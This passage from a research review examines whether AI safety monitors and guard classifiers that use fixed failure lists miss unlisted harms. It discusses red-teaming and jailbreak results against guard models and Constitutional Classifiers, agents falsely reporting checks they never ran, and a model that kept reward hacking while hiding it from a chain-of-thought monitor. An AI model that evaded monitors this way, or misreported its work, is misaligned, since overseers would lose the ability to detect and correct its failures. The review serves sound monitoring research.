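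Like Liu and colleagues with DT-Guard, other developers use rationales in training but don't have the finished monitor write them. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a guard model that learns from written rationales and then compresses them into internal steps. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies a similar idea to two competing hypotheses, safe and unsafe, which resembles the two-sided argument of the deliberative monitors. Such designs are fast, but a reviewer looking into a missed failure has no original rationale to read, and a reconstructed rationale may not show whether the monitor considered anything outside its list.

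### Reasoning and low false-alarm rates

Reasoning can improve a monitor's average accuracy but make it miss more harmful cases when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models that reason before classifying with the same models answering directly. Reasoning usually made them more accurate at the default threshold, but at a threshold where only 1% of harmless cases triggered an alarm, the reasoning models caught far fewer harmful cases. Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard and GuardReasoner, though those two models also differ in other ways.

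| Comparison | Recall at 1% false alarms, direct answer | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chegini and colleagues: fine-tuned Llama, safety | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Chegini and colleagues: QwQ-32B, safety | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Na: LeanGuard and GuardReasoner | 44.8% | 10.1% |

This happens because models become overconfident as they reason. In one example, a model's estimate of the chance that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% over the course of its reasoning. False alarms like this get the same extreme scores as real failures, so no threshold can separate them. This seems to conflict with Na's finding that confidence stays flat, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Chegini and colleagues also tracked only harmless cases that the model went on to flag, where confidence is likely to have risen.

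For unlisted failures, the danger is that scores fall close to zero. AutoMonitor-Bench suggested that a lower threshold might recover many of the failures that a narrowly trained monitor misses. This works only if the monitor scores those failures somewhat higher than harmless cases. Suppose that a monitor answering directly would give the false database report a 30% chance of being a failure, when most harmless transcripts get less than 10%. A threshold of 25% would catch it. If the monitor first reasons through its list and finds no match, it might conclude that the transcript is safe and lower the score to 1%. A threshold low enough to catch the failure would then also flag many harmless transcripts. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

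The studies of scheming monitors can't settle this question, because their main measure covers all false-alarm rates up to 20%. Storf's monitors also score suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10, which allows very few thresholds. Chegini and colleagues found that confidence stated in words or numbers was much less useful at a 1% false-alarm rate than the probability the model assigned to its answer, and that on several datasets the stated confidence caught nothing.

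Their best remedy was to average a model's scores with and without reasoning. On one test of whether answers about COVID-19 were faithful to their sources, QwQ-32B caught 27% of the unfaithful answers without reasoning, 71% with reasoning, and 79% when the two scores were averaged, all at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a monitor that reasons through a taxonomy, averaging would also give some weight to a judgment made before it worked through its list.

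## Can a classifier with a fixed list tell that an input belongs to no class on it?

Computer vision researchers encountered this problem long before anyone built language-model monitors. For example, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal will eventually receive a photograph of an eleventh. Open-set recognition is the study of classification when some test inputs belong to none of the training classes. The field has exact definitions, some proofs and more than a decade of experiments, mostly on images.

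### Why a closed list always produces an answer

A standard neural classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit for class i. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1, so some listed class always has the highest probability.

Suppose the monitor in the migration example is a classifier of this kind, with three classes: test tampering, destructive action and credential misuse. For transcript A it computes logits of 2, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which gives probabilities of about 63%, 23% and 14%. For transcript B it computes logits of −2, −3 and −3.5. The exponentials are much smaller (0.135, 0.050 and 0.030), but their total is smaller by the same factor, so the probabilities are again about 63%, 23% and 14%.

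Transcript B matched every class far less well than transcript A, but softmax gives both the same probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 4 from all of them doesn't change its output. A rule that rejects inputs with a low top probability would therefore accept both transcripts or reject both.

Most monitors also have a "no failure" option. If its logit is always 0, "no failure" gets 8% for transcript A and 82% for transcript B. Transcript B's weak match to the listed failures now affects the output, but it counts as evidence of safety. This is correct if transcript B shows ordinary work, but wrong if it contains the false report about the database check, which doesn't closely resemble any of the three listed failures. In a real classifier, the "no failure" score depends on the transcript too, so it might also fall when something looks odd.

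A language model that writes its verdict in words could name any failure. Its instructions and training examples, not its architecture, restrict it to the list.

### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. Its example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog, and that side has no outer limit, so the classifier labels a raccoon that falls there a dog, however far it lies from every dog in the training data.

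They call the region far from all known examples open space. Open space risk is the fraction of the classifier's accepted region that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 otherwise. O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. If the classifier accepts a region with a volume of 100, and 90 of that is far from any known example, the risk is 0.9. Open-set recognition means finding the f that minimizes

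R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how heavily that error counts. Ordinary training minimizes only the error on the training data, so nothing discourages the classifier from claiming open space. Scheirer and colleagues' own method put a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, which left a slab of space for "dog" instead of half of everything.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

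openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Training classes are the ones the classifier learns from, target classes are the ones it must identify, and testing classes are all the ones it encounters. If a monitor learns to identify three failure types and only those three occur, openness is 0. If twelve types occur, openness is 1 − √(6/15), or 37%. The formula suits benchmarks better than deployed monitors, since nobody knows how many kinds of failure an agent will produce.

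Openness is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers that knew 1,000 classes of photographs, first against 1,000 unknown classes and then against 10,000. Openness rises from 18% to 59% by the formula, yet performance fell by only about 0.6 points. Choosing unknown classes that closely resembled the known ones, instead of dissimilar ones, lowered AUROC by five to six points. The number of failure types missing from a taxonomy may likewise matter less than how closely they resemble the types on it.

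### OpenMax, step by step

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) replaced the softmax layer of an image classifier with OpenMax, a layer that can label an input "unknown".

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. Each vector holds the scores for all classes, since a hammerhead shark also scores fairly high as other sharks and very low as a baseball.
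2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve estimates how likely an input at a given distance is to be an outlier.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of its highest-scoring classes. Reduce each of those scores according to how much of an outlier the image appears to be.
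4. Add up everything that step 3 removed, and use the total as the score for an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

The logits in the earlier example were 2, 1 and 0.5. If the input is so unusual that step 3 keeps only 30%, 50% and 80% of them, the scores fall to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the removed total of 2.0 goes to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" 60% and the leading class only 15%.

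Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which the network classifies with near certainty. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the network without any rejection, but only 3,450 more than softmax with the best threshold. It did especially well on the fooling images, which are a less common problem than unknown classes. It could still fail when an unknown class was close to a known one. For example, an unfamiliar kind of shark produces much the same pattern of scores as a familiar kind.

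### Better classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their known classes also tended to be better at telling known classes from unknown ones. Across the standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for telling the two apart. With a wider range of network designs and 1,000 known classes, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

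They then used longer training, more varied images and similar techniques to raise an ordinary classifier's average AUROC on six benchmarks from 79.0 to 92.8. Scoring each image by its highest logit instead of its highest probability raised the average to 94.6, slightly above the best specialized methods. The highest logit reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It is 2 for transcript A and −2 for transcript B.

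If this carries over to monitors, good training on listed failures should also help with unlisted ones, contrary to the blindness hypothesis. But the correlation is across classifiers that share a list, so it isn't evidence of what happens when a list replaces a model's general judgment. AUROC also doesn't reflect threshold problems like those of the trained monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found the same relationship in newer classifiers that match an image to class names supplied by the user, but no clear relationship in object detectors. Adding class names made the classifiers worse at both recognizing known classes and rejecting unknown ones. Lengthening a failure taxonomy may have a similar effect, and the longer list would still omit some failures. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* notes that even a benchmark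 with 314 predefined risk blocks cannot handle unseen risks.

### What a classifier responds to

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why the highest-logit method works. A trained network contains many feature detectors, each responding to some pattern in the image. According to the hypothesis, an unknown object gets a low score mainly because familiar features are absent, rather than because the network detects anything new.

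In a network trained on six classes, an image from a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, and an image from an unknown class about six. Dietterich and Guyer also blurred the objects in photographs to learn which features depended on the object and which on the background. They then examined 857 images from unknown classes. In the image that the network scored as most novel, missing object features that normally count in favor of the class accounted for about 83% of the drop in the top score.

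The hypothesis also explains why new classes that resemble old ones are hard to detect. If a new class shares enough features with an old one, it activates the familiar detectors and gets a high score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) concludes that some errors are irreducible in a closely related task, deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Many methods for this task check whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, which is not the same as checking whether it belongs to something new. If the network never learned features that separate a new class from the old ones, no measure of distance between features can tell them apart. The best measure also depends on what the unknown inputs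 are like, which the developer doesn't know.

A monitor trained only on listed failures could have this problem. If its training never required comparing an agent's final report with the log, it may have no internal feature for a mismatch between them, and could give an honest report and a false one nearly identical scores. The problem should be milder for a large language model, which starts with far more features than a small image classifier. Vaze and colleagues found tentative evidence of this: one of their models, whose earlier training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes, departed from the usual trend.

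### What no detector can guarantee

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, training a detector only on known classes cannot guarantee that it will get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every possible set of unknown classes, however much data it has. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from a known or an unknown class. Even without overlap, the guarantee fails for models of limited capacity (finite VC dimension, which covers most neural networks) that can accept infinitely many inputs.

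Suppose every case of test tampering in the training data involves an edited test file, and the agent from the earlier example skips failing tests by editing a configuration file instead. This is a new variant of a listed failure if the developers define tampering broadly, and an unlisted failure if they define it narrowly. The training data is the same under both definitions, so a detector trained on it must give the same answer under both and will be wrong under one of them, even if the developers collect more examples of edited test files.

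*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved a similar limit, that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

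Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even if known and unknown inputs never overlap and the detector has unlimited training samples. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They also showed that detection becomes learnable if unknown inputs always lie more than some fixed distance from known ones, because the detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. Detection is also learnable if the distributions are sufficiently smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

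These theorems show that a monitor's success at catching unlisted failures depends on what those failures are like, not that it must miss them. The distance condition looks doubtful for monitoring, because an agent hiding sabotage has a strong incentive to make it resemble ordinary work. A false report made through carelessness also reads much like an honest one.

### Unfamiliar work is usually harmless

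These methods are also harder to apply to monitors. An image classifier succeeds if it labels every unfamiliar object "unknown", but a monitor has to find failures, and most unfamiliar transcripts contain none.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are unlike anything in the monitor's training data. Five of these contain an unlisted failure, and the other 45 show harmless work with new software. A perfect detector of unfamiliar transcripts flags all 50, so only 10% of its alerts are real failures. It also misses any unlisted failure in a familiar-looking transcript.

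Vaze and colleagues draw a similar distinction for images, between new classes and other changes, such as a different style of photograph. They warn that some benchmarks may reward a classifier for detecting the change in style. A monitor could likewise appear to detect a new failure when it is only responding to a new log format.

Novelty scores may still help choose which transcripts people should read, but they can't replace a judgment about harm. A more practical question is whether a monitor can recognize both that something is harmful and that no category on its list describes it.

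### Removing half the categories

*ProGuard* tests whether a guard model can recognize that its list doesn't cover a harm. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, on 87,000 examples. The taxonomy has 11 categories and 28 subcategories. For each example, the developers shuffled the category codes, so that the model had to read the definitions, and removed some categories at random. If the right category was still on the list, the model had to choose it. Otherwise, it had to recognize that nothing on the list fit and make up a name for the harm.

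The reward has several parts. The model earns one point for a correct safe/unsafe verdict on the user's request and another for a correct verdict on the response. If the example is unsafe, it can earn a third point for the category:

- half a point for correctly judging whether the list covers the harm
- up to half a point more for the right category or, if that category is missing, for a name close in meaning to the true one

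To score an invented name, a text-similarity model compares it with a bank of synonyms for the missing category.

When a request and response are both unsafe and their category is missing from the list, a model gets three points for flagging both and naming the harm well, two for flagging both but forcing the harm into a listed category, and none for calling both safe. This reward penalizes a miss more than a wrong name. It also teaches the model that the correct verdict is still "unsafe" when no listed category applies. Augmented Policy Training never teaches that, because it always leaves at least one violated category on the list.

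For the test, the developers removed half the categories from each taxonomy and asked the models whether each of a set of unsafe inputs fitted any remaining category. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 32 | 36 | 64 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 28 | 34 | 68 |
| ProGuard, text | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| BeaverTails-V | 43 | 51 | 63 |
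| ProGuard, text and image | 30 | 43 | 60 |
| LlavaGuard | 19 | 57 | 67 |
| ProGuard, image | 15 | 48 | 58 |

The two commercial models usually chose a listed category anyway. Gemini's lowest score, 15%, means it recognized only about 8% of the harms whose category was missing, assuming it rarely rejected a category that did fit. The prompt printed in the paper includes the instruction "do not force-fit into an unrelated category". If the commercial models received this instruction, it had little effect.

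ProGuard-7B's scores are less impressive than they look. If half of the inputs belong to removed categories, a model that always answered "none of these" would have 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 would be 67%. ProGuard-7B scores barely above that on two test sets and below it on the other five. It doesn't reject every category, since it picked the right category for 77% of the text examples when it had its full taxonomy. But on LlavaGuard's images it picked the right one only 30% of the time, so its high F1 there may come partly from rejecting categories too readily. Separate figures for precision and recall would show how well it distinguishes inputs from removed categories from those that belong to the remaining ones.

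Naming the missing category was harder. On a scale from 0 to 100, ProGuard-7B averaged between 6 and 33 on the seven test sets, Gemini between 4 and 36, and GPT-4o-mini below 9. The scale seems reasonable, since people who compared two names agreed with its ranking more than 80% of the time.

Two examples in the paper show what can go wrong. In one, the prompt lists no categories. A user asks what unethical confinement practices a rusty cage in a photograph might imply, and ProGuard flags the request as "Animal Cruelty". This counts as a success in the test, but the question seems harmless, and the model's main argument is that the subject could distress a sensitive viewer. A monitor that learns to flag harms outside its list may also flag more harmless inputs. In the other example, an image shows a knife near a hand. ProGuard warns of accidental injury but chooses the category for self-harm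 and suicide, which its prompt defines as intentional. It appears to have forced the image into a listed category despite its training.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and there seem to be no published results on this test for newer ones. Newer models may well be more reliable at following the instruction not to force-fit.

### A wrong name or a missed harm

Every input in this test was unsafe, so a model that forced a harm into a listed category that didn't fit still raised an alarm. The score therefore measures mislabelling, not missed harm.

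| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the input and says no category fits | 5 | 60 |
| Flags the input under a listed category | 90 | 0 |
| Passes the input as safe | 5 | 40 |

Monitor B recognizes far more of the gaps in its list and would do much better on ProGuard's test. But it misses 40 harmful inputs, while Monitor A misses five. Most developers would prefer Monitor A, unless they handle alerts automatically by category.

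The paper's other results suggest that detecting harm and recognizing that it fits no listed category are largely separate abilities. With ordinary prompts, average F1 for safe/unsafe verdicts on text requests was 91% for GPT-4o-mini and 90% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and ProGuard-7B. The three models detect harm about equally well but differ greatly in how often they assign it to a listed category that doesn't fit.

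The safe/unsafe score with half the categories removed is missing. It would show whether a shorter list makes the classifier miss unsafe inputs or only put them in the wrong category. Deleting an error definition from the prompt of Park's judge would be a similar test. The experiment would need little more than the existing test sets, some harmless inputs and a second run with the full list.

The research on familiarity suggests that any extra failures a monitor misses because of a fixed list would mostly resemble ordinary work, since a new failure that resembles a listed one should still trigger an alarm under the listed failure's name.

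*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports some detection results, though they concern narrow training data, not a shortened list. It compares a general-purpose Qwen model with QwenGuard, a guard model trained on LlavaGuard's data. LlavaGuard's taxonomy covers harms such as hate, violence and sexual content but has no category for spam, political content or general deception.

| Type of harmful image | General-purpose model | QwenGuard |
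|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 36 | 51 |
| Shocking | 47 | 74 |
| Violence | 69 | 50 |
| Illegal activity | 38 | 25 |
| Deception | 34 | 23 |
| Political | 23 | 12 |
| Spam | 23 | 4 |

QwenGuard scored lower on all three types that its taxonomy lacks. Spam had the largest drop, perhaps because it looks like ordinary advertising. But QwenGuard also scored lower on violence and illegal activity, which its taxonomy covers, so missing categories can't be the whole explanation. A single score per category doesn't show how much of each drop came from extra misses.

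## What has red-teaming of safety classifiers shown about unlisted failures?

Red-teaming a safety classifier usually starts from a list. A developer picks some forbidden questions and pays people to get them answered, or researchers rewrite known harmful prompts until a guard model passes them. When they succeed, the classifier has missed a new variant of a listed harm. For the monitor in the migration example, a typical exercise would offer a reward for tampering with tests unnoticed. It would offer nothing for getting a false report about a database check past the monitor, so it could run for thousands of hours without revealing that the monitor misses such reports.

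Red-teaming has therefore shown a lot about new variants but little about unlisted failures, for which benchmarks built from somebody else's list provide better evidence.

### New prompts for familiar harms

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

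| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that labeled every prompt harmless would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. But the different mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

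The smaller Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its detection rate fell far less than Qwen3Guard's. But it started from a much lower rate, and it wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. If Qwen3Guard flagged extra prompts at random until it raised as many false alarms, it would catch 42% to 48% of the harmful new prompts, which would close most of the gap with the smaller Granite Guardian. The larger Granite Guardian's detection rate fell by 38 points, so the whole family doesn't share the small drop.

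Young suggests that benchmark contamination, where test prompts or close copies of them were in a model's training data, may explain part of the gap. If so, Qwen3Guard's 91% partly reflects memorization, and its score on new prompts is closer to its real ability. The new prompts may also be harder. Across all ten models, error rates were 9% to 28% on the categories of one public benchmark but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Developers could have trained on any of these, so contamination alone probably doesn't explain the variation. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't separate contamination from a change in prompt style. A large set of newly written but straightforward harmful requests would help separate the two, because a model that had learned to recognize harm should still catch those.

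Most of the failures were on new variants, since the new prompts mainly present familiar harms in unfamiliar ways. A few may have been unlisted for some models. Young scored every model against the same correct answers even though their policies differ, and one of the printed examples could pass for an ordinary business question. The sample is small, and its margin of error of about eight points is too large to rank the three models that did best on new prompts.

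Two of the guard models sometimes failed in a way unrelated to taxonomies, by answering the harmful request instead of classifying it. They did this in 11% and 14% of their responses.

### Somebody else's list

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how guard models handle failures missing from their lists. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and education, and extracted over 400 risk categories. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics. None of the 19 guard models tested was designed around these categories, so the benchmark mixes failures that are on the models' lists with failures that are not.

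The guard models performed very unevenly across categories. On Instagram's rules, their average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. Almost every safety taxonomy includes hate speech, while few include identity misrepresentation. Missing categories may not account for the whole difference, since some categories may also be harder to judge from a short text.

The Llama Guard series is a clearer example. The first version had no category for misinformation, and its F1 on misinformation was 0.045, so it caught only 2% or 3% of cases. Its average F1 over all 23 Instagram categories was 0.29. By the fourth version, F1 had risen to 0.69 on misinformation and 0.61 on average. The later versions had longer taxonomies, but also newer base models and different training data, so we can't credit the longer taxonomies with the whole improvement. F1 on hate speech fell from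 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth, and Kang and colleagues warn that covering more risks may weaken performance on common ones.

A violation in a new domain may still be a familiar kind of failure, however. WildGuard, a guard model for general harms, caught 77% of the financial violations. Its F1 of 0.87 implies it flagged only about 1% of the harmless financial examples, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Many of the violations involved fraud or disinformation, which a general guard model may well recognize without financial training. Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of the violations, but by the same calculation it flagged almost half of the harmless examples, so it could barely distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones.

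Kang and colleagues also tested new variants in isolation. They took harmful examples that five of the strongest guard models had all caught, then altered them to evade detection. WildGuard missed 20% of the altered examples and a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 93%. The models had caught the same harm before the alteration, so a missing category can't explain the misses. Yet Granite Guardian's model of that size had the smallest drop in Young's test. A guard model's robustness to one set of new variants is evidently a poor predictor of its robustness to another, and presumably an even poorer predictor of its robustness to unlisted failures.

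### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has put much more red-teaming effort into a narrower kind of classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a constitution that lists forbidden and permitted topics. A language model wrote requests covering each topic, then harmful and harmless responses to them. The researchers also paraphrased and translated the examples and added known types of jailbreak. They then trained one classifier to screen users' prompts and another to screen the model's responses as it wrote them.

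The tested prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The main concern was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a domain. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

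But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its low miss rate shows little about what a usable classifier would miss.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. The test included techniques missing from the classifier's training data, so it measured performance on new variants of a listed harm. False alarms were much more common near the forbidden topic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, but only 1.5% of an easier set.

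In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to human red-teaming to test four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
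|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first stage, stronger second stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions, so its earlier success had not lasted. No participant found such an attack on the final system in about 1,736 hours. No one found one for the third design during the bounty program either, but experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

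The final system is probably more robust, though finding only one vulnerability is weak evidence of that. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns.

The constitution covered every forbidden question, so all of these vulnerabilities were new variants. Much of the improvement came from giving one classifier both the prompt and the response. The older classifiers had the right categories, but each received only part of the exchange, like a monitor that never receives the agent's final report.

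### Teaching a classifier to ignore other harms

Developers may want a monitor to ignore unlisted failures, and Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest example. For the version that covers chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues list bomb-making, phishing and ransomware among the "harmless" topics. The training data teaches the classifier to let these topics through, on the assumption that other safeguards will deal with them.

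When the researchers left out all the training examples generated from the harmless list, the classifier's detection of chemical-weapons jailbreaks fell by more than 40%. Leaving out only the examples of harms unrelated to chemistry also reduced performance, especially for the classifier that checks responses. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to limit false alarms, and flagging a phishing request counts as a false alarm under a chemical-weapons policy. A classifier that flags harm in general would need a higher threshold, so it would miss more chemical-weapons requests.

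Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers performed worse if they started from a model already trained to be harmless. They suggest that such a model's own idea of harm conflicts with the narrower definition. A monitor needs a general sense of harm to catch unlisted failures, but in this case that sense apparently made the classifiers worse at applying the list.

Nobody has measured how much detection of other harms the classifier lost, and Anthropic had little reason to, since it never meant to rely on this classifier for them. The same method is dangerous when a developer uses it to build a company's only monitor. The list of harmless topics then determines what the whole system does not flag, and some topics may be on the list only because nobody thought of a harmful version.

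### How finely a list divides the harms

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies Anthropic's recipe to a much broader range of harms. HaloGuard is a guard model for prompts. Its constitution has 46 policies, 29 on harms and 17 on harmless topics, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The smaller of the model's two versions averaged an F1 of 91% on seven benchmarks, four points above the best competing model in the comparison.

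Its developers say they use so many subcategories because a language model given a broad instruction, such as "write requests about fraud", tends to repeat a few typical cases. Narrower instructions make it produce a wider range. They write that "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution".

Finer subcategories mainly help with new variants of listed harms. Dividing fraud into fifty subcategories should produce training examples of unusual frauds, but not of harms that none of the 29 policies covers. HaloGuard has a general policy for other harms, but the training examples for that policy also have to come from subcategories that somebody wrote down.

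HaloGuard's developers describe one harm that the classifier misses by design. It detects requests for harmful help, so an insult that contains no request scores near zero. The developers therefore left a benchmark of abusive speech out of their evaluation, and they plan to develop a separate taxonomy for such speech. They could predict this unlisted failure without red-teaming because they already knew about the harm.

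The HaloGuard researchers checked errors in a way that would make an unexpected gap much harder to find. They reviewed 1,420 cases where the classifier disagreed with a benchmark, using HaloGuard's own constitution to decide which was right. They concluded that 77% of the apparent misses they reviewed were mistakes in the benchmark, which lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of these corrections are sensible, since one benchmark had labeled a request for a joke about men as harmful. But if a benchmark correctly labels a harm that the constitution omits, this method will treat the label as a mistake and count the classifier's miss as a correct answer.

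By contrast, only 3% of the reviewed false alarms were benchmark mistakes. A reviewer who judged the same cases without the constitution might reach similar conclusions. Comparing the two sets of judgments would show how many of the "mistakes" were gaps in the list.

### Optimizing against a fixed check

Red-teamers deliberately look for what a classifier misses. Training can also unintentionally lead an AI system to behaviors that a fixed check misses. If the check penalizes only some forms of a bad behavior, training discourages those forms, and the others may become more common because they still earn a reward.

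In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers training a model on coding tasks lowered its reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model cheated somewhat less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

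In a hypothetical example, a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them. After training with a penalty, the model cheats on 50 and the monitor catches 2. Someone who sees only the alerts would think cheating had fallen by about 98%, but it has fallen by half, and undetected cheating has risen from 20 cases to 48.

In OpenAI's experiment, the model kept cheating on tests, which the monitor was meant to detect. But the evidence disappeared from the model's reasoning, and the monitor had no access to its actions, so a listed failure became harder to detect. Penalizing a model for everything on a failure taxonomy might also push it toward unlisted failures, but the experiment didn't test that.

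Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could reduce false alarms by adding harmless topics wherever a previous version of the classifier had refused too much. This works well if the refusals were mistakes. But if a classifier correctly flags a harm that its constitution doesn't mention, the developers would record a false alarm, and the next round of training could teach the classifier to stop flagging that harm.

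## Which designs keep the gains while leaving the list open?

A developer who wants to use a failure list without its blind spots can let the monitor add entries, build the list from the system's own traces, change the rules at run time, or add a second monitor that doesn't use the list. Nobody seems to have measured how many unlisted failures any of these designs catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the evidence for each is indirect.

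### An open slot

The simplest change is to let the monitor report failures that aren't on its list. IBM researchers tried this in *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Lin et al., 2025) on agents that manage industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool data centers. They asked GPT-4.1 to label 881 traces from these agents with MAST's 14 failure modes, and let it describe up to two failures per trace that MAST didn't cover.

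GPT-4.1 described one new failure in each of 185 traces and two in each of another 164, for a total of 513 descriptions. Many repeated the same idea in different words, so the researchers grouped them in four steps.

1. They reduced each description to a short label and explanation.
2. A small language model turned each summary into a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings lay close together.
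3. K-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centers, sorted the summaries into groups. The researchers tried values of k from 2 to 7 and chose 6, which gave the most clearly separated groups.
4. They named each group after the description closest to its center.

| New failure type | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Ineffective error recovery | 160 |
| Overstated task completion | 122 |
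| Confusing output format | 110 |
| No handling of tool errors | 53 |
| Ignored feedback | 41 |
| Invalid action format | 27 |

An example of the second type is the migration agent reporting a check it had never run. The 122 cases make up 24% of the descriptions but at most 14% of the traces.

These labels are weakly validated. Patel and colleagues report no expert check of them. Four experts did check how well language models scored the agents' performance on 40 tasks, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them less than Llama 4 Maverick did (kappa of 0.44 versus 0.55). The researchers therefore used Maverick for scoring, but they still used GPT-4.1 to search for new failures. We don't know how many of the 122 agents really overstated their work, or how often GPT-4.1 described a failure in a trace that had none.

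Some of the failures may not be new either. MAST's "no or incomplete verification" category already covers much of what the judge called overstated completion, and the researchers could place all six groups under MAST's three broad headings. So GPT-4.1 may sometimes have used the open slot for a failure already on the list.

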